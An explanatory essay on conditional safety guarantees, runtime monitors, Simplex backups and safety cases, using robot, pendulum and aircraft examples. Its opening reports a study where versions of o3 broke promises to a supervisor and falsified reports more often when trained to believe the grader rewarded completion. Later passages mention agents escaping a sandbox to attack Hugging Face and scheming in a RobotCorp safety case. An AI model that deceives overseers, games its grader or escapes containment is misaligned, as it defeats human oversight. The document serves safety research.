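Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for a way to tell the two apart. The team, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, took four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. For the honesty experiment, they trained two copies each of an early and a late version on invented documents, such as news articles and memos. One copy was trained on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could complete a programming task only by breaking that promise.

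| Version of o3 | Broken promises if the grader rewards task completion | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A developer who tested only the copies in the last column would have seen broken promises fall from 24 to 9 per cent and might have concluded that training made the model more honest. The other column shows that the late version's honesty depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

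The researchers also tested all four versions on harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. During training, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users or OpenAI's leadership. When the documents set users against leadership instead, the results changed comparatively little. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to the grader in particular, not to authorities in general.

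Højmark and colleagues point out that this evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. Training on invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. The percentages do not describe the o3 model that OpenAI released, because these versions had no safety training. The study concerns the evidence for a premise and does not test a formal certificate. It suggests that test results can become less informative as training increasingly rewards good ones.

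### Why a certificate still has an advantage over testing

Optimization is a much smaller problem for a certificate than for ordinary testing. Fiedler and colleagues note that once the safe set contains only safe inputs, the rest of the algorithm cannot violate the safety constraint. Kang and Kim prove a similar result for AI systems that propose candidates to a correct checker. Every acceptance is correct no matter how the system produces its candidates, and a more capable system only changes the order in which the checker receives them.

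Testing on randomly chosen cases offers no such protection. In the example with 1,000 actions, thorough testing would correctly show that 99 per cent of them are safe. The optimizing system would still take a dangerous action 97 per cent of the time, because it does not choose actions at random.

To have this advantage, a certificate must cover all permitted actions together. Suppose each of 1,000 actions has its own safety bound, which has a 99.9 per cent chance of being valid. If the errors are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one bound is wrong, and an optimizing system may pick an action whose bound fails. SafeOpt's theorem avoids this problem because δ covers all inputs and rounds together.

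A certificate also limits the risk from a premise that may be false. Suppose the engineers see a 1 per cent chance that the premise is false, in which case 10 of the 1,000 certified actions are dangerous. For one random choice, the probability of harm is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. For the optimizing system, it is 0.01 × 0.97, or nearly 1 per cent. Optimization makes the risk almost a hundred times larger, but **the risk cannot exceed the probability that the premise is false**, even if the system searches for dangerous actions. Engineers can therefore lower the limit by finding better evidence for the premise.

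### Premises that the system can change

This limit holds only if the system cannot influence whether the premise is true. No robot can change the strength of gravity or the rules of arithmetic, so engineers who are 99.9 per cent sure of such a premise can remain so whatever the robot does. But many premises describe things that a system affects by acting, learning or changing its surroundings.

A robot that mops floors can make a premise of its safety certificate false by doing its job. Suppose the certificate is based on the robot being able to brake at 1 m/s², which is true on a dry floor. From a speed of 1 m/s, it stops within 0.5 m. On a wet floor it can brake at only 0.5 m/s², so it needs 1 m. The engineers may have found that the floor is dry 99 per cent of the time, but they measured this before the robot started mopping. A planner that is better at getting floors clean makes the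 premise false more often.

Learning can have the same effect on premises about the system itself. The Lyapunov method uses a bound L_π on how quickly the policy's action changes from one state to the next. If an update makes the action change more quickly, the old bound may be too low. Engineers can fix this by calculating a new bound from the updated policy, but they have no such formula for honesty. In the o3 experiment, beliefs about the grader changed the rate of broken promises by 16 percentage points early in training and by 78 points late. Tests of the early version would therefore have been a poor guide to the late one.

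Changes in the surroundings can build up slowly. A pendulum controller that tries many vigorous settings wears out the bearing, and the clearance may then change by more than 3 cm per unit of gain. People may also get used to a robot and walk closer to it.

A system can also discover that a premise was false from the beginning. In the July 2026 sandbox escape, the defenders' premise about the package registry was false before the agents arrived. OpenAI had tasked the agents with finding and exploiting weaknesses, and Kang and Kim report that about 700 of them then attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents did not make the premise false, so better evidence about the registry would have been enough to correct it, whereas better evidence about dry floors does not help when the mopping robot itself wets them.

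Engineers can account for the robot's mopping in the world model. They can assume that the robot brakes at only 0.5 m/s² wherever it has mopped, or have the verifier reject any plan that crosses a wet floor at full speed. The certificate then requires a minimum grip between wet tiles and the robot's wheels, rather than a dry floor. Mopping does not change this minimum, and engineers can measure it before deployment.

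Murray takes a similar approach to neural networks. The new certifier calculates how large rounding errors can become for the given weights, rather than treating the errors as negligible. It certifies an image only if the gap between scores is large enough to cover these errors as well. Raising L would not have worked, because rounding can change the scores by a fixed amount however close two images are. The new certifier rejected every certificate that the search had refuted, and on all but one of the image data sets it rejected few valid ones. Its guarantee still depends on the computer following the standard rounding rules, but nobody can change those rules by choosing different weights.

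## Can the premises be monitored while the system runs?

An *applicability monitor* checks during operation whether a certificate's premises still appear to hold. It can detect readings that violate an assumed Lipschitz constant, but no finite set of readings can confirm that the constant is correct. The first detectable violation may come before an accident or only when the accident happens.

### Testing a Lipschitz constant

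Take two readings y and y′ at inputs a distance d apart. If the Lipschitz constant L and the noise bound E are valid, the true values differ by at most L·d, and each reading is within E of its true value. Therefore

|y − y′| ≤ L·d + 2E.

A larger difference refutes the premises. No sharper test is possible with the same readings. Suppose every pair of readings y₁, y₂, … at inputs x₁, x₂, … passes. Then the function

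g(x) = minᵢ (yᵢ + E + L·d(x, xᵢ))

changes by at most L per unit of distance and lies within E of every reading. A machine that satisfies both premises could therefore have produced these data.

The LoSBO example had L = 2, E = 0.1, a threshold of 0 and a first reading of 1.0. At a distance of 0.3, the test allows a difference of 2 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.8, so a second reading below 0.2 refutes the premises. But only a reading of at least 0.1 shows that the second input was safe, because the sensor may read 0.1 too high. If E is valid, the possible results are:

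| Second reading | Is L = 2 refuted? | Was the second input safe? |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.2 to 1.8 | No | Yes |
| From 0.1 to just under 0.2 | Yes | Yes |
| From −0.1 to just under 0.1 | Yes | Unknown |
| Below −0.1 | Yes | No |

We can therefore be sure of an early warning from the monitor only if the reading falls between 0.1 and 0.2. If the reading is −0.3, we discover the error and the accident at the same time.

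This range of readings shrinks as the distance grows. At a distance of 0.1 it extends from 0.1 to 0.6, and at 0.35 it disappears. At 0.45, the largest certified distance, only readings below −0.1 refute L = 2, and a reading that low means the input was certainly unsafe. LoSBO tends to choose inputs near this distance.

Smaller steps can reveal a false premise before an accident. Suppose the first reading was exact and the function really falls by 4 per unit. A step of 0.3 gives a true value of −0.2, which is an accident. A step of 0.2 gives a true value of 0.2 and a reading between 0.1 and 0.3. Any reading in this range shows that the input was safe and refutes L = 2, which allows no reading below 0.4 at that distance. A step of 0.1 would be safer still but might reveal nothing, because the reading could be as high as 0.7 and L = 2 allows readings down to 0.6 there.

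The engineers could therefore limit each step to 0.2. Even that step would cause an accident if the slope exceeded 5, so the early warning depends on a weaker premise, that the true slope is at most two and a half times the assumed one.

An alarm also doesn't show which premise is false. A wrong L, a loose sensor cable and a worn bearing can all produce the same contradiction. Engineers can narrow down the cause by repeating an earlier trial with the same input. The distance between the inputs is then zero, so L doesn't affect the test and the two readings should differ by at most 0.2. If the repeat gives 0.7 instead of 1.0, either the sensor error exceeds 0.1 or the machine has changed.

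Finding a new value for L is harder. If the second reading at a distance of 0.3 is 0.15 and E is valid, L must be at least (0.85 − 0.2)/0.3 = 2.17, but the true slope may be 4. LoSBO would also have to recompute its safe set.

### Established, violated or unknown

Gopinath recommends that a monitor report each premise as established, violated or unknown. A premise is unknown if the evidence for it is missing, out of date, ambiguous or of uncertain origin. The monitor for L = 2 can only report "violated" or "unknown". Without the "unknown" result, a monitor would have to show a green light after every passed test, and an operator might take that as proof.

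Some premises can reach "established". The proofs for 123 software libraries in section 6 cover inputs of up to 64 MB, and a program can check a file's size before passing it to a library. This check covers the exact file the library would receive, and the program can reject an oversized file before the library processes it.

Evidence can also go out of date. Gopinath describes two AI agents that share a budget of 10, with a supervisor who signs only totals of up to 5. One agent spends 2, and the supervisor signs that total and lets the other agent act alone. That agent then spends 6, which the automatic budget check accepts because the new total of 8 is less than 10. The supervisor's signature is still genuine, but it confirms only the earlier total of 2, and the supervisor would have refused to sign 8.

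The monitor is itself a program that can be wrong. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) proposes verifying a software component before deployment under stated assumptions about its environment, then monitoring those assumptions during operation. But an input-handling library may change the format of the data before the component receives it, so engineers also need to prove that an alarm corresponds to a real violation of the assumptions.

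Many monitors report a level of confidence instead of a definite result. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) studies how to combine these levels across the assumptions behind a proof about a neural network. Suppose three monitors each accurately report 95 per cent confidence in a different premise. If the premises are independent, the probability that all three hold is about 86 per cent. Without that assumption, it can be anywhere from 85 to 95 per cent. Gopinath adds that even a well-calibrated confidence level is not a universal guarantee, and that engineers need evidence that the calibration applies under the conditions of use.

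### Detecting a failure in time

A correct alarm can prevent harm only if there is time to respond effectively. Gopinath points out that a premise may hold when the monitor checks it and fail during the next action. Prevention therefore requires a time margin, a limit on how much can change between checks, or some other argument that covers that interval.

The mopping robot from section 7 needs 0.5 m to stop from 1 m/s on a dry floor and 1 m on a wet one. Suppose its certificate assumes the floor is dry and allows it to come within 0.5 m of an obstacle at full speed. If the robot is at that distance when its wheels begin to slip, and its sensor detects water only then, it brakes immediately but still hits the obstacle at about 0.7 m/s. The monitor worked, but the emergency stop also depended on the floor being dry.

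A sensor that detects water ahead of the robot can prevent the collision. At 0.7 m/s, the robot can stop within 0.5 m even on a wet floor. Slowing from 1 to 0.7 m/s on dry floor takes about 0.26 m, and the robot may travel another 0.1 m before it reacts, because the sensor checks ten times a second. The sensor therefore has to detect water at least 0.36 m ahead.

Gopinath's general rule is that a fallback's guarantee must not depend, without qualification, on the premise whose failure triggered the fallback. With the forward-looking sensor, the robot slows down while its wheels are still on dry floor, so the fallback relies on a premise that still holds. Without such a sensor, the robot must always leave enough room to stop on a wet floor, so there is no point in monitoring whether the floor is dry.

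The monitor also has to work out the consequences of what it observes. Zou (2026), in *What Today's “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, gives the example of a self-driving car that engineers have validated for certain levels of visibility. If fog comes in, the car has to detect it and determine what it can still do safely.

### A simple backup for a complex controller

Engineers call the combination of a monitor and a fallback *runtime assurance*. In its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, an advanced controller normally runs the system, and a monitor switches to a simple backup controller when the system nears an unsafe state. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the purpose as letting the advanced controller act only while the assumptions behind its behaviour hold. Engineers do not have to verify the advanced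 controller.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which the main controller was a person. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 during a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, then levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

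The switch to the backup has to happen before the danger becomes unavoidable. A trolley that rolls towards a wall at 2 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s² needs 2 m to stop. If it is still moving at 2 m/s when it is 1.5 m from the wall, it has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the collision. Hobbs and colleagues therefore define the safe set as the states from which the backup can keep the system within its safety limits permanently.

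Suppose the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds whether the trolley could still stop after one more step at 2 m/s:

- At 2.35 m from the wall, one more step leads to 2.15 m. The trolley could still stop there, so the advanced controller stays in charge.
- At 2.15 m, one more step would lead to 1.95 m, which is too close. The backup brakes now, and the trolley stops 0.15 m from the wall.

By the same kind of induction as in LoSBO's proof, the trolley is safe whatever the advanced controller proposes, if the model is right.

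Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, note that a Simplex system lets the advanced controller operate only within the backup's certified region. If the trolley's brakes were twice as strong, it could come as close as 1 m at 2 m/s. To enlarge the region, Jäger and colleagues switch between several backup controllers depending on the situation.

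### The premises that a backup adds

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that engineers do not have to verify the backup controller either. Their method repeats four steps:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller proposes a plan that begins with this command and ends somewhere safe. For the trolley, this could be "continue for 0.1 seconds, then brake until you stop".
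3. A decision module simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, it replaces the stored one. If it is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the module keeps what remains of the old plan.
4. The system carries out the next command of the stored plan.

In a simulation of 15 F-16s that had to cross a circle, neural networks alone caused a collision. With the decision module, the aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet apart. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann points out that this architecture makes verification easier. A verifier has to show only that the backup could still recover after the next step or two, not that the advanced controller will always be safe.

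The safety theorem assumes that there is a safe plan at the start and that the decision module accepts only plans that remain safe forever. The second assumption depends on an accurate model of the system, because the module uses the model to judge plans. Mehmood and colleagues do not consider this requirement excessive, since conventional control theory also needs an accurate model.

The monitor and the backup both rely on the same figure for the brakes, so they fail together if the brakes are weaker than assumed. If the floor is wet and the trolley brakes at only 0.5 m/s², the monitor still waits until the trolley is 2.15 m from the wall, and the trolley hits the wall at about 1.4 m/s. Engineers can assume 0.5 m/s² from the beginning, but the trolley must then start braking 4 m from the wall.

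*Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a paper on backups for perception systems, gives a related reason for using different technologies: extra copies of a component remain vulnerable to faults they share, including design faults. If a camera-based program overlooks a child, a second copy will probably overlook the child too, whereas a radar may not.

The monitor also relies on its own sensors. With a faulty navigation system, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its requirements therefore prohibit automatic recovery when a supporting subsystem has failed, which leaves the pilot in control. This fallback is sensible only if the pilot is conscious.

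False alarms are another difficulty. Hobbs and colleagues report one pilot's view that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to switch Auto GCAS off. To avoid this, the engineers studied when pilots would pull up and aimed to start recoveries less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Starting earlier would leave more room for errors in the model but would interrupt pilots more often.

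### Irreversible actions and premises nobody can observe

A backup can help only if the system still has a safe state to return to. A drone can land and a fixed-wing aircraft can circle, but a controller cannot take back a dose of medicine or a published secret. Gopinath concludes that periodic monitoring cannot protect an irreversible action if a premise can fail arbitrarily fast just before the action.

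Designers can sometimes make an action reversible for longer. For example, a bank can hold a payment for a day before sending it. Gopinath's protocol for AI agents keeps each proposed change tentative until all the required checks succeed, and it requires the evidence to refer to the exact change that takes effect. Such delays give the monitor time to find a problem, but they do not help with harm that appears only after the delay ends, such as a drug's side effect that takes years to develop.

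No useful sensor exists for some premises, such as the choice of clearance as the pendulum's measure of safety. A monitor for a chatbot can record what the chatbot writes, but not what every reader will do with it.

A monitor based on the world model can also miss whatever the model leaves out. If the household robot's only sensor fails to detect a child, its data still fit the model of an empty room. According to Gopinath, premises that nobody can observe need outside evidence, a cautious bound or a weaker safety claim. For example, the engineers could assume a child may be standing anywhere the sensor cannot reliably detect one.

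### Does a guarantee make monitoring pointless?

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a monitor that compares incoming data with the world model and hands control to a trusted backup if the two don't match. Ammann's revised thesis for ARIA's programme also includes monitoring as an additional layer of defence. In a comment under the post, Zac Hatfield-Dodds calls runtime monitoring an excellent idea, but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee!"

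The objection is that advocates who plan for their guarantee to fail should not call it a guarantee. It is not an objection to monitoring or formal methods. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that a portfolio of approaches is valuable in such a new field.

A monitor checks the premises, which someone can doubt even when certain of the proof. Suppose the engineers see a 1 per cent chance that a premise is false. If a monitor would detect the failure in time in 80 per cent of such cases, and the backup then works, the risk from a false premise falls from at most 1 per cent to at most 0.2 per cent. The engineers also need evidence for the 80 per cent figure, and that evidence has to apply to the situations the system brings about.

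The proof also makes the monitor more useful by identifying what to watch. A general anomaly detector has to separate the unusual readings that matter from the many that don't. LoSBO's proof needs only a few premises, and as long as the machine does not change, the test for L and E finds every contradiction between them and the readings.

Hatfield-Dodds is right about guarantees that people present as unconditional. If secure hardware made harm physically impossible, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose, there would be nothing to monitor. Another commenter on Ammann's post, who works on Guaranteed Safe AI, similarly considers "guaranteed safe" a misnomer, because the approach adds some layers of protection to others, each of which has holes.

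## What can a conditional guarantee add to a safety case?

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. A conditional certificate can be one step in such an argument. Its contribution depends on how much risk remains after engineers account for the chance that a premise is false.

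### The remaining risk

Let q be the chance that at least one premise is false, and r the chance of harm if so. If all the premises are true, the certificate limits the chance of harm to δ. Adding up the two cases gives

P(harm) ≤ (1 − q)·δ + q·r ≤ δ + q·r.

Suppose engineers run SafeOpt with δ = 0.01 and are 80 per cent confident that their norm bound B is high enough. For r, they use the 13.4 per cent violation rate from section 3, where SafeOpt ran with a quarter of the true norm. The risk for one tuning campaign is then at most

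0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.134 = 0.035,

or 3.5 per cent, although the algorithm's settings say 1 per cent. More than three quarters of this risk comes from doubt about B.

| δ | Confidence in B | Risk if r = 13.4% | Risk if r = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 3.5% | 20.8% |
| 0.01% | 80% | 2.7% | 20.0% |
| 1% | 95% | 1.6% | 6.0% |
| 1% | 99% | 1.1% | 2.0% |

Making δ a hundred times smaller raised β by only 0.23 in the pendulum example. But it lowers the risk only from 3.5 to 2.7 per cent, and even δ = 0 would leave it at 2.7 per cent. Raising the confidence in B from 80 to 87 per cent instead would lower the risk by as much.

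The value of r is also uncertain. The researchers chose the function that produced the 13.4 per cent because it showed many violations, and a larger error in B could produce a higher rate. Engineers who know nothing about r have to set it to 1, which gives the last column.

*Confidence* (Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, 2007) derives the same worst case for safety claims in general. If an expert has doubt x that a system's failure probability is below y, the chance that it fails on its next use is at most x + y − xy. Engineers who need a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 often argue for 1 in 10,000 and assume that the margin covers their doubts. By this formula, for the margin to be enough, they must be 99.91 per cent confident in the stronger claim, because 0.0009 + 0.0001 = 0.001. If they needed a failure probability below 1 in 100,000, they would have to be more than 99.999 per cent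 confident in the claim they argued for. Bloomfield and colleagues think that real experts would hardly ever express such confidence, and that nobody would believe them if they did.

They also asked 12 experts to judge a safety-critical system. Three had strong doubts and estimated a very high failure rate. The others were about 90 per cent confident that it would fail in fewer than 1 in 100 demands, but the average failure probability implied by their beliefs was about 1 in 100 because they allowed a small chance of much higher rates.

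### Five premises at once

LoSBO's safety proof allows no chance of error if its premises hold, so δ is zero and all the risk comes from q·r. The proof has five premises: the starting inputs are safe, L is valid, no sensor error exceeds E, the machine does not change during tuning, and the safety measure is the right one.

If engineers are 95 per cent confident in each premise and the premises are independent, their confidence in all five is

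0.95⁵ = 0.77.

If the five premises are independent, being 95 per cent confident in all of them together requires about 99 per cent confidence in each. If they may not be independent, as with the three monitors in section 8, 95 per cent confidence in each premise could mean anywhere from 75 to 95 per cent confidence in all five. For example, a worn bearing could make L too low and also violate the premise that the machine stays the same.

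The result also depends on how carefully the engineers listed the premises. Combining all five into a single premise, "the model is adequate", and assigning it 95 per cent does not reduce the risk.

### Why these confidence levels are hard to justify

The engineers cannot measure their 80 per cent by running the pendulum. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) studied a similar quantity, the probability that a system is perfect. They call a system perfect if it will never fail in a critical way, however long it runs.

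Their work began with the British nuclear power station Sizewell B, where two separate systems can shut down the reactor. One contains about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody expected it to be free of faults, and the requirement was at most one failure in 1,000 demands. The other is hard-wired and so simple that it might contain no design faults.

Testers can estimate a failure rate by running a system many times. Littlewood and Rushby consider this feasible for rates down to about 1 in 10,000. But tests can only refute a claim that the system is perfect, just as readings can only refute a claimed Lipschitz constant.

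Littlewood and Rushby interpret the probability of perfection by imagining the program as a random draw from all the programs that the same development process could have produced for the same problem. The probability is the share of these programs that are perfect. For the pendulum, the equivalent is how often engineers who derive L in this way choose a valid value. Estimating this would require a long record of earlier cases, and even then one could identify only the invalid values that some reading had refuted. The rest might be valid, or they might be invalid without anyone having measured in the right place to find out.

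A machine-checked proof is strong evidence of perfection, but Littlewood and Rushby point out that it shows correctness only against a specification, which may be flawed. The final number is therefore an assessor's degree of belief. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues likewise expect expert judgement to remain necessary, because assessors can rarely be certain that a safety claim is true.

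Such a number can still be useful for assessing whether a single system will run for its whole life without failing, a need that Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues mention in *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection*. A system that fails once in 10,000 demands on average has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 demands. If assessors are 99 per cent confident that a system is perfect, its chance of surviving any number of demands is at least 99 per cent.

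The number also helps when there is a backup. Suppose the software at a plant like Sizewell B fails on a demand with probability p, and the hard-wired system is imperfect with probability q. The plant is in danger only if the software fails and the hard-wired system is imperfect. Learning that the hard-wired system has a fault somewhere doesn't change the probability that the software fails on this particular demand, so the probability of danger is at most p·q. With p = 1/1,000 and q = 1/100, that is 1 in 100,000. One cannot multiply the failure rates of two ordinary systems in this way, because some demands may be difficult for both.

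Assessors do not know p and q exactly, and their doubts about the two may be connected. If the software fails a test, they may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would affect both systems. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a separate probability C for common causes, and suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value. In the example, this doubles the risk to 2 in 100,000. British assessors often reject claims stronger than about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, because some doubt about the requirements always remains.

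The pendulum's engineers can use the same reasoning to lower r. Suppose they add a mechanical stop that fails in 1 per cent of the campaigns that need it. With LoSBO and a 20 per cent chance of a false premise, the risk falls to at most 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.2 per cent. The calculation fails if a common cause, such as a loose mounting, defeats both the stop and the certificate.

### What a certificate contributes

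LoSBO's proof gives reviewers who doubt that the tuning is safe a finite list of things to check, because every accident must involve a false premise or an error in carrying out the algorithm. Without a certificate, they would have no obvious place to start. Some items on the list are still open-ended. For example, the premise that clearance is the right measure of safety could be false for many reasons, such as an overheating motor or a loose cable. But reviewers can consider such problems separately from questions about the slope and the sensor.

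The list also helps engineers decide which evidence to gather. Suppose they assess each premise separately and are 99 per cent confident in the starting inputs and in the sensor limit, 98 per cent confident that the machine will not change and that the safety measure is right, and 80 per cent confident in L. If the premises are independent, the engineers can be 75 per cent confident that all five hold. A calibration test that made the sensor limit certain would raise this to only 76 per cent, while a physical argument that raised their confidence in L to 95 per cent would raise it to 89 per cent.

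Engineers can also use the guarantee to calculate how much caution each doubt requires, which they could not do from a record of 100 runs without an accident. After the first reading of 5.2 cm, with a sensor error of at most 0.2 cm and a threshold of 2 cm, LoSBO certifies every gain within 3/L of the one tried, which is 1 unit for L = 3 and half a unit for L = 6. If engineers are 80 per cent confident that the slope is at most 3 and 97 per cent confident that it is at most 6, they can raise their confidence in the assumption by 17 percentage points by halving their steps. With L = 3, doubling the allowed sensor error to 0.4 cm would shorten the first step only from 1 to 0.93 units.

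Certificates from different suppliers can be combined if one supplier's conclusion is another's premise. If one certificate proves that A implies P, and another proves that P and C together imply Q, then A and C together imply Q. For example, a manufacturer might guarantee that its sensor errs by at most 0.2 cm between 10 and 40 °C. The engineers can then replace LoSBO's premise about sensor error with one about room temperature, which they can check with a thermometer.

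*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when the parts of a safety case do not fit together. It develops a safety case for RobotCorp, an invented company that wants to use a coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write software for robots that work alongside people. One danger is *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues a goal that its users do not share.

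Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that its models lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. RobotCorp could not adopt it as it was. The case depended on Google's oversight, which customers do not get with the model. Earlier reviewers had interpreted "severe harm" as more than $1 billion in damage, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. The case also had known, unresolved weaknesses. Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers publish component safety cases with explicit conditions of use, as suppliers of safety-critical parts for cars and railways do.

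A list of premises also shows users when to stop relying on a certificate. In the RobotCorp case, the claim about the agent's code covers one combination of model version, supporting software and permissions. After a change to any of these, the agent may only propose code until the company has repeated its checks. If the pendulum's engineers replace the motor, they have to reconsider L and the starting gain, but not the sensor limit. Some premises can fail without anyone changing the system, which is why the runtime checks in section 8 are useful.

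### False confidence, empty guarantees and misdirected effort

A reader who sees "safe with probability 99 per cent" may overlook the condition and treat a 3.5 per cent risk as a 1 per cent risk. A formal proof makes this mistake more likely because its calculation leaves out any doubt about B.

The people who write a safety case can also mislead themselves. Barrett and colleagues use the term *pathological coherence* for a case that seems consistent only because its writers ignored awkward facts or drew the system's boundary too narrowly. For example, if a model of a pendulum leaves out motor temperature, no proof about that model can contradict the claim that the motor stays cool. Barrett and colleagues also warn that AI systems can produce convincing safety documents without anyone understanding the system better. In the RobotCorp case, the agent's own tests and explanations therefore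 don't count as evidence until someone has confirmed them independently.

A guarantee can also be correct but empty, either because its premises contradict each other or because one of them merely restates the conclusion, such as "the planner never proposes a dangerous move". A certificate is also of little use if it covers a household robot that never moves, or a SafeOpt run that never starts because B is too high.

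Engineers can test for such emptiness by describing a realistic system that satisfies all the premises and still does its job, or by making the system dangerous on purpose and checking whether the verifier still accepts it. IronFleet, one of the distributed systems in section 6, failed the second kind of test.

Proofs can also divert effort from more useful work. A team that spends a year reducing δ from 1 to 0.01 per cent has lowered the risk in the example by less than one percentage point. Feakins and colleagues discuss a broader objection from Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. They agree that it can otherwise become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise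 that confirms a decision already made.

Greenblatt's objection is strongest when developers write the argument last. If they identify the premises first, they can use the arithmetic to decide which experiments to run. If they don't use a certificate this way, it is probably less useful than the tests they could have run instead.

### How safety cases record premises and doubts

A safety case for the pendulum could start with the claim that tuning will not damage the machine. LoSBO's theorem reduces this claim to the five premises, which become claims that need their own evidence. For example, a calibration report might support the sensor limit, and a calculation from the motor's data sheet might support L.

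In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) assess confidence in a safety case from four perspectives: logical soundness, probability, dialectical examination and residual risks. A certificate contributes mainly to logical soundness, because it shows that the claim follows from the premises. Dialectical examination means searching for *defeaters*, specific reasons to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence.

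Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, give the example of a small drone. The claim that it can fly safely in the current wind has the defeater "unless unexpected wind shear or turbulence occurs at higher altitudes". They found that engineers record such objections inconsistently, which makes it easier to game an audit and project false confidence. From 46 papers, they derived 16 criteria for documenting a defeater and turned them into a standard card organized by six questions. A card for the pendulum might look like this:

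| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is the doubt, and how did someone find it? | A worn bearing could make the clearance change by more than 3 cm per unit. A mechanic noticed play in the arm. |
| When did it arise? | At the inspection before the second tuning campaign |
| Who raised and reviewed it? | The mechanic and the control engineer |
| Why does it matter? | The engineers derived L = 3 for a new bearing. If the slope is steeper, LoSBO may certify an unsafe gain. |
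| Where does it apply? | To this arm after 500 hours of use |
| How do the engineers deal with it? | They use L = 4, which shortens the first step from 1 to 0.75 units, and repeat the starting gain after every fifth trial. The bearing could still fail suddenly between these checks. |

The last entry matters most for a conditional certificate, because it records what could still go wrong after the repair and what should prompt a new review. Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards in two case studies and leave wider tests, including user studies, to future work.

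Safety cases should also record deliberate simplifications. The certificate for the household robot in section 5 depended on the robot stopping instantly, which no real machine does. If the robot rolls 2 cm before stopping, the simplification may be close enough to the truth, and the engineers can add 2 cm to the required distance. Barrett and colleagues checked four apparent simplifications in Google DeepMind's case, including the assumption that an AI system's stealth resembles a human's. None qualified as close enough to the truth. Three lacked sufficient evidence and became defeaters, and RobotCorp's new controls had made the fourth unnecessary.

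AI developers' published policies contain little information about the assumptions on which their measures against loss of control depend. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the documents in which 12 companies describe how they manage catastrophic risks. One of the 65 criteria was whether a company states these assumptions. Ten of the 12 companies scored 10 per cent or less on this criterion. Google DeepMind received 50 per cent for acknowledging that such measures need assumptions, for instance about a model's propensities, but it did not state the assumptions behind specific measures.

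These scores cover only what companies commit to in their frameworks, not model cards, research papers or internal practice, so a company may know its assumptions better than its score suggests. Still, outsiders cannot challenge an assumption that a company has not published. Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025, not the revised version of February 2026.

Feakins and colleagues find a related weakness in safety cases for frontier AI. Many of these cases justify deployment only after development is complete, and treat a system as safe because testers have found no serious problem. Engineers, by contrast, make an aircraft engine safe by reducing its hazards throughout development, and tests are only one part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues also criticize a published example that cites evidence for the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks,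 but gives no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

A certificate can supply such a connection, at least for a narrow claim. A reader can follow each step of LoSBO's proof from a sensor reading to the safety of an untested gain. But Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to struggle with the complexity of general-purpose neural networks. They also stress that some risk always remains, and that a named person or organization must decide whether to accept it. For the pendulum, that person or organization would have to decide whether to accept the 3.5 per cent.

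The RobotCorp case shows how precise numbers can make missing evidence harder to notice. Its main claim is that the coding agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. Barrett and colleagues divide this limit among three sources of harm: 1 in 20,000 for human malice, 1 in 40,000 for the agent's mistakes and 1 in 40,000 for scheming. These add up to 1 in 10,000, but their own list of 18 defeaters includes the objection that this target has no derivation and no assessment of confidence.

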